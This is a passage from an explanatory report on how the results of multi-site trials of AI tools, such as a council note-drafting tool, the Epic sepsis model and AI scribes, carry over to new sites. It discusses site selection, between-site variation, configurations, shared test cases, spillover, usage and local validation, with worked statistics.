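The first pair matches the candidates best, but matches poorly if eventual users hold more interviews through interpreters. Bouyamourn's method would choose the second pair, which has the smallest worst-case distance. With many features and sites, an algorithm finds the shift that most worsens the current selection's match, then chooses new sites to guard against every shift found so far. It repeats these steps until the worst case stops improving.

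Bouyamourn tested the method on data from 75 schools in a Tennessee experiment on class size. Each selection method chose from 40 schools drawn at random. The other 35 stood in for the eventual users, and the simulation made them more disadvantaged by up to three standard deviations. The table gives the average error in test-score points.

| Method of choosing schools | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
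|---|---|---|---|
| Directional method | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.61 |
| k-median | 0.37 | 3.83 | 8.97 |
| Synthetic purposive sampling | 1.91 | 1.73 | 7.01 |
| Random within groups | 2.58 | 1.75 | 6.11 |
| Random | 1.63 | 4.18 | 9.12 |

The directional method loses almost no accuracy when there is no shift and does much better when there is one. But the simulation gave it the correct direction in advance, which Bouyamourn acknowledges is unrealistic, and did not test what happens when the direction is wrong. The ranking of the other methods may not be reliable either, since random selection within groups did worse than simple random selection when there was no shift.

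In a second test, each method chose six of the 81 pairs of Moroccan villages in a study of small loans. The loans raised yearly profits by about 2,000 dirhams on average, but giving more weight to villages with poor business prospects changed the average effect to a loss of 723 dirhams. The directional method had the smallest error, 2,181 dirhams, which was still three times the size of that loss. Choosing sites well may therefore not be enough to predict results when the eventual users are very different from those in the trial, even if evaluators know how they differ.

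### Identical software used in different ways

Of these programmes, the Opower letter is probably the most like a software product, because every supplier sent almost the same one. Its effect on energy use still ranged from 0.5% to 2.6%. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.45 percentage points and the average standard error was 0.18, so most of the variation reflected real differences between sites. Supplying the same AI model to every council would not by itself ensure similar results.

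The effects of a drafting tool can vary more between sites than those of a letter, because staff decide when to use the tool and how carefully to check what it writes. In the UK stethoscope trial, most GP practices stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Predictions for an AI tool may still be more accurate than those for charter schools, because a charter school is a whole institution with its own teachers and curriculum.

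Errors in the AI tool's drafts may be easier to predict than errors in the final notes, which also depend on staff. If the model confuses speakers on poor recordings at one council, it will probably do so at any other council with similar recordings and the same configuration. Reviewers could report separately how often the tool makes an error and how often staff correct it. A new council could then combine the tool's error rate with a short test of how often its own staff correct errors.

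Choosing start dates by lottery doesn't make 24 volunteer councils representative of others, or remove the extra effort that a trial may attract. Managers who know that reviewers are counting errors may give staff more training and more time to check drafts, much as Chinese officials spent more during policy trials. Evaluators should record this extra time and spending so that a new council can see what the result required. They could also review another sample of notes six months after the study ends, without announcing the date, to see whether the checking has lapsed.

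## When site differences make the results uninformative

Even a well-run rollout leaves a range of plausible results for a council outside it. The rollout's findings are uninformative for that council when the range includes the level at which the council would change its decision.

Suppose the 25th council will reject the note-drafting tool if it would fail more than 3% of the time there. The median failure rate among the tested councils is 2%. In log-odds, 3% is 0.416 above 2%, so the chance that the 25th council's rate exceeds 3% is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.416 / τ, where τ is the between-site standard deviation. The table also shows the result for a more tolerant council.

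| Between-site standard deviation, τ | Chance that the rate exceeds 3% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | almost zero |
| 0.8 | 30% | 2% |

With a standard deviation of 0.8, the study largely settles the question for a council with a limit of 10%, but a council with a limit of 3% still can't be confident either way.

How much risk is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake would be. If buying a tool that breaks the limit is five times as bad as turning down one that meets it, the council should buy only when the chance of a breach is below one in six, or 17%. It would then buy at 8% and refuse at 30%, even though a tool with a 30% chance of a breach probably meets the limit.

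Epic's sepsis model shows the same problem. A hospital willing to examine up to five flagged patients for each real case needs a positive predictive value of at least 0.20. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems, and the model's value was clearly above 0.20 at two, right at it at a third and well below it at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.145 at a fifth system, Tufts Medicine near Boston. A hospital outside these five systems with the same limit can't tell from these results whether to switch the alerts on.

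The range can be too wide or in the wrong place because of unequal error detection, supplier updates, untested kinds of case, too few sites, faults in a shared model or reliance on volunteers. Local configurations, spillover between sites and unequal use can have the same effect, and collecting more data with the same design does not fix these three.

### When every site has its own configuration

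Suppose a northern council has a failure rate of 2% and a southern council has a rate of 4%. Each has written its own prompts and connected the tool to its own records. The first two rows of the table show what evaluators observe, and the last two show what would happen if the councils swapped configurations.

| Cases and staff | Configuration | Rate if configuration causes the gap | Rate if cases and staff cause it |
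|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | Northern | 2% | 2% |
| Southern | Southern | 4% | 4% |
| Southern | Northern | 2% | 4% |
| Northern | Southern | 4% | 2% |

Both explanations fit the observed results perfectly. If a new council with cases and staff like the southern one copied the northern configuration in the hope of doing better, its failure rate would be 2% under one explanation and 4% under the other. Its limit lies between these rates, so the results don't show whether it would meet that limit. Reviewing more notes or adding more councils would not help if each council had its own configuration.

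Differences in configuration matter less to a council that will configure the tool in its own way, as the tested councils did. The spread in results between those councils already includes the effect of these differences, so the usual prediction interval still applies. The differences become a problem when someone wants to choose a configuration, or to adjust the results for case mix as if every council ran the same product.

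The sepsis model is a documented case. Four health systems had each tuned it separately, while Tufts, the fifth site, ran the untuned version. The AUROC at Tufts was 0.86, in the middle of the 0.82 to 0.92 range at the tuned sites. This comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning, because Tufts also has different patients, and Tuttle and colleagues measured performance over a different period before sepsis began.

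Another result from Tuttle and colleagues is more useful because only a setting changed while the patients stayed the same, so any difference in performance must come from that setting. Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence using the scores already recorded at Tufts. The average AUROC, measured score by score, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

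### One set of test cases for every site

Evaluators can compare sites' live configurations by running one fixed set of cases through each. Because the cases are identical and staff don't correct the results, any difference in output between sites beyond random variation comes from the configuration.

US hospitals have done this for years with drug-safety software, although the software follows fixed rules and is not AI. In the Leapfrog Group's test, staff enter 10 to 14 fictitious patients into the hospital's working records system, order drugs for them and note which warnings appear. The score is the share of unsafe orders that trigger a correct warning. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) used the test to compare how Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug warnings, performed as supplied and as hospitals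 had set it up. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Medi-Span.

| Unsafe orders that triggered a warning, 2018 | As supplied | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 94% | 66% |
| Wrong for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Given by the wrong route | 50% | 95% |

Individual hospitals' overall scores ranged from 24% to 100%. Differences between records-system suppliers accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation among the 358 hospitals in the full study, which covered 2017 to 2019. In a later study that Co and colleagues cite, 16 hospitals from a group that shared a records system and a drug database still scored between 26% and 89%. A buyer who relied on the supplied version's score of 94% would have been badly misled about most hospitals.

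The supplied version shows every possible warning, which would overwhelm staff, so some of the missing warnings were probably left out on purpose. The score counts only missed warnings, and a test for AI would need to count false alarms too. Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different test of equal difficulty to stop hospitals from tuning their systems to the questions. Co and colleagues expect AI to vary more than fixed rules because local data affect it, and they want hospitals to run a similar test on AI systems at least once a year.

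For the councils, evaluators could assemble 500 recorded conversations, with consent, and have every council's tool draft a note from each. Using the same recordings also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the northern configuration makes errors in 50 drafts and the southern one in 70, and 40 of the recordings lead to errors in both. The gap is four percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Two separate sets of 500 recordings would give a standard error of about 2.1 points, too large to establish that the configurations differ.

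If both configurations make errors on the same share of recordings, the gap in live failure rates probably comes from differences in cases or staff. However, the test set has to include enough recordings of each kind of case, because a configuration may fail only on interpreted interviews. Evaluators can then report error rates for each kind and weight them by a new council's case mix. They should also replace some recordings each year and have each configuration draft every note several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

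Test cases can't replace reviews of real work. Leapfrog bases its test cases on real ones, but *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* warns that other factors may affect how these systems perform with real patients. For example, Co and colleagues note that many hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date. A warning that works for a test patient whose record lists a pregnancy will not appear for a real patient whose record omits it. Similarly, council test cases would measure errors in drafts before social workers correct them.

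A simpler remedy is to require the same settings everywhere, but this removes only one explanation for differences between sites. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested a chest X-ray system at its default threshold and still found that accuracy varied between centres. The centres may have differed in their patients, X-ray equipment and image processing, among other things, and the study could not separate these effects. Buying a system jointly also does not ensure that sites use the same settings. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* describes a programme for 66 English hospital trusts in which IT systems, governance and data quality varied locally.

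### When waiting sites already feel the effect

The comparison with waiting councils assumes that the tool has not reached them. But councils may share an out-of-hours team, agency staff or a training service. If a shared team already uses the tool, some of a waiting council's notes will benefit from it. If waiting councils receive a share s of the effect, then:

measured effect = (1 − s) × true effect

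Suppose the tool cuts the error rate from 3% to 2%, and waiting councils get 30% of that reduction. Their rate is then 2.7%, so the study measures an effect of 0.7 percentage points instead of 1. Collecting more notes would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Researchers who expect this much spillover also need about twice the sample to detect the smaller difference, because the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − s)², where s is the share of the reduction that waiting councils get.

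Spillover doesn't change the failure rate with the tool, so a council that cares only about its 3% limit can ignore it. But it matters to a council that requires a one-point improvement, because if evaluators know only that s is between zero and one half, a measured effect of 0.7 points could mean a true effect anywhere from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, a faulty setting gave some control clinicians access to the tool. This affected 45 visits, about 1% of the control group, so by itself it could have shrunk the estimated effect by only about 1%. Agweyu and colleagues also excluded 254 visits in which departures from the protocol had blurred the distinction between the groups. The trial did not measure what control clinicians learned from colleagues who had the tool, so neither figure accounts for it.

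Researchers can plan for spillover even if they can't prevent it. *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, a trial of a reporting app without AI, randomised whole health facilities and allowed for 30% contamination in its sample size. In practice, 8% of control sites used the app. A lottery could similarly assign councils that share staff as a group, so that they all start together. This would leave fewer independent units to assign, only eight if the 24 councils form groups of three.

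#### Measuring spillover directly

A design that randomizes at two levels can estimate spillover instead of just limiting it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used this design in a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large Chinese hospital. They randomly assigned doctors to an exposed or an unexposed group, then offered an AI chatbot before the appointment to a random half of the exposed doctors' patients and to none of the unexposed doctors' patients.

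Comparing the half of an exposed doctor's patients who got the offer with the half who didn't gives the effect of the offer. To measure the spillover, we can compare patients without the offer across the two groups of doctors, because these patients differ only in whether their doctor also saw patients who had access. Chen and colleagues found no difference in the second comparison, so doctors don't seem to have changed how they treated patients without the offer.

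That is reassuring about one hospital, but only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so fewer than one in ten of an exposed doctor's patients had used it. Social workers who use a drafting tool every day have far more opportunity to pass on habits. Evaluators could copy the design by randomly choosing some groups of councils, then giving the tool to only half the councils in each chosen group. With 24 councils, the spillover estimate would be very imprecise, so it would still be worth asking staff at waiting councils how often they use the tool or work with people who do.

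### When sites use the tool for different shares of their work

A tool can have the same failure rate at two councils and still produce different total numbers of failures. In the next table, each council writes 10,000 notes. The failure rate at both is 2% with the tool and 3% without it, but staff use the tool for 30% of notes at one council and 90% at the other.

| | 30% use | 90% use |
|---|---|---|
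| Notes written with the tool | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Failures in those notes | 60 | 180 |
| Failures in unaided notes | 210 | 30 |
| All failures | 270 | 210 |

The second council has three times as many failures from the tool but fewer failures overall. Each council would have had 300 failures without the tool, so the tool reduced failures by 30 at the first and 90 at the second. An evaluator who compared overall error rates without recording how much each council used the tool would conclude that it works three times as well at the second. A new council couldn't tell which result to expect, no matter how many notes reviewers had checked.

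Some people can use an AI system far more than others do. In a pilot described in *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*, individual clinicians used an AI scribe for between 30% and 89% of visits. Nobody recorded why they didn't use it for the other visits.

Access can differ even more than use. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied AI scribes at five US academic health systems. The share of clinicians studied who had a scribe ranged from 7% at Mass General Brigham to 64% at Yale New Haven. Having a scribe was associated with an average of 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. If that saving were the same at every site, the average saving across all clinicians studied would be about one minute at Mass General Brigham and ten at Yale.

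Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes. But clinicians mostly chose whether to have a scribe and how much to use it, and those who gained most had the best reason to keep using it. A hospital that ordered everyone to use the scribe might therefore not get the larger saving.

Staff also choose which cases to use a tool for, which can distort its failure rate. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors used a scribe in 18% of 10,344 emergency visits, and those patients were younger than the rest (median age 38 versus 41). If social workers at one council use the tool only for simple interviews, its failure rate there may be much lower than at a new council that uses it for every interview.

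The remedy is to record, for each note, whether staff used the tool and what kind of case it was. Evaluators can then report the failure rate for each kind of case and the share of those cases in which staff used the tool. Contracts should require suppliers to provide these records. Rotenstein and colleagues could not determine how heavily 452 of the 1,809 scribe users relied on the product, partly because some suppliers couldn't provide the data.

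Effects require more care, because users and non-users differ. Chen and colleagues compared everyone offered the chatbot with everyone not offered it, then divided the difference by the share who used it:

effect per use = effect per offer / share who used it

The offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, so the effect per use was 4.6 / 0.17, or about 27 points. This calculation assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it, and the result applies only to the kind of patient who accepts. If another hospital persuaded half its patients to use the chatbot, multiplying 27 by 0.5 would predict a fall of about 14 points, but reluctant users might take the advice less seriously.

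A new council therefore needs an estimate of how much its own staff will use the tool, as well as the results from elsewhere. It can get one with little effort by giving the tool to one team for a few weeks and checking the logs, although use may drop as early enthusiasm fades.

### Local validation or pooled evidence

Many researchers conclude from such differences that every site should test the system itself. A local test covers the site's own configuration, cases, staff and level of use, so evaluators don't have to assume that the site resembles others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction models performed worse in outside studies than in the company's own figures, and that results varied greatly. It recommends local validation and locally chosen thresholds.

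The main objection is that small sites don't have enough cases. A site needs about 480 reviewed notes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 2% one at the usual 5% significance level. At 200 notes a quarter, reviewing that many takes more than seven months. Distinguishing 3% from 2% takes about 1,750 notes.

Measuring the tool's effect locally is harder still. Even if a council could randomise which notes staff wrote with the tool, it would need about 3,800 notes written with it and 3,800 without it to reliably detect a fall from 3% to 2%. Most councils could never run a test that large alone. If full local validation were required, small councils would in practice either go without the tool or run a test too small to find anything, and then be reassured when it showed no significant problem.

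Councils also often have little evidence from comparable settings, which makes suppliers' claims hard to question, according to ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026), an account of a Cambridge University workshop with council staff. The account suggests common requirements for suppliers, shared testing and better exchange of results. A shared set of test cases would especially suit small councils, because a council that writes 50 notes a month can test a system on the same 500 recordings as one that writes 5,000.

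#### Combining the two

A new council can use the spread of results at tested councils to form a starting estimate of its own failure rate, then update it with a small local sample. This is the partial pooling described earlier, applied to a council that now has some results of its own. The table shows the chance that the new council's failure rate exceeds 3%, assuming it comes from the same distribution as the other councils' rates.

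| Evidence | If τ is 0.3 | If τ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled results only | 8% | 30% |
| Pooled results, plus 4 failures in 200 local notes | 5% | 13% |
| Pooled results, plus 8 failures in 200 local notes | 25% | 65% |

Using the earlier cut-off of 17%, a council that would have refused the tool at 30% would now buy it if reviewers found four failures. The 200 local notes alone would have left the chance at about 21%, which is above the cut-off. With eight failures, the council should hold off in both columns. But if τ is 0.3, it has good reason to review more notes before giving up, because an unusual local result is more likely to be random variation when the tested councils barely differ.

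Adding the local notes to the pooled total would be a mistake because it would hide the higher local failure rate. Eight failures in 200 notes is a rate of 4%, but adding them to 240 in 12,000, a rate of 2%, gives an overall rate of 2.03%. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations of models that predict how long patients go without an event such as dementia. A few local cases made little difference when mixed with thousands from elsewhere.

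Their own method builds separate models from the pooled data and from each site, then weights the models using the local cases. With moderate differences between sites and 25 local cases, its average error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for a model built from the local cases alone. With 150 local cases, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008. Without any local cases, the method did no better than ordinary pooling, and did worse when sites differed greatly. On real data from ten US dementia centres, it matched or beat ordinary pooling at nine.

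The results support collecting at least some local data, but the sample sizes don't apply to the councils. Bayly and colleagues were predicting individual patients' outcomes, not estimating the rate of a rare error, and 25 council notes would most likely contain no failures.

Partial pooling can also hide a serious local problem if the new council is unlike the others. Suppose reviewers find 20 failures in its 200 notes, a rate of 10%. With τ at 0.3, pooling would pull the estimate down to about 5%. But a result so far outside the expected range is a sign that the starting assumption is wrong, so the council should suspend use and look for the cause rather than rely on the pooled estimate. It could start with the common test cases, which would show within days whether the configuration was at fault.

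For rare but serious failures, the council has to rely mostly on evidence from elsewhere. If a failure affects one note in a thousand, a local sample of 200 notes has an 82% chance of containing no example.
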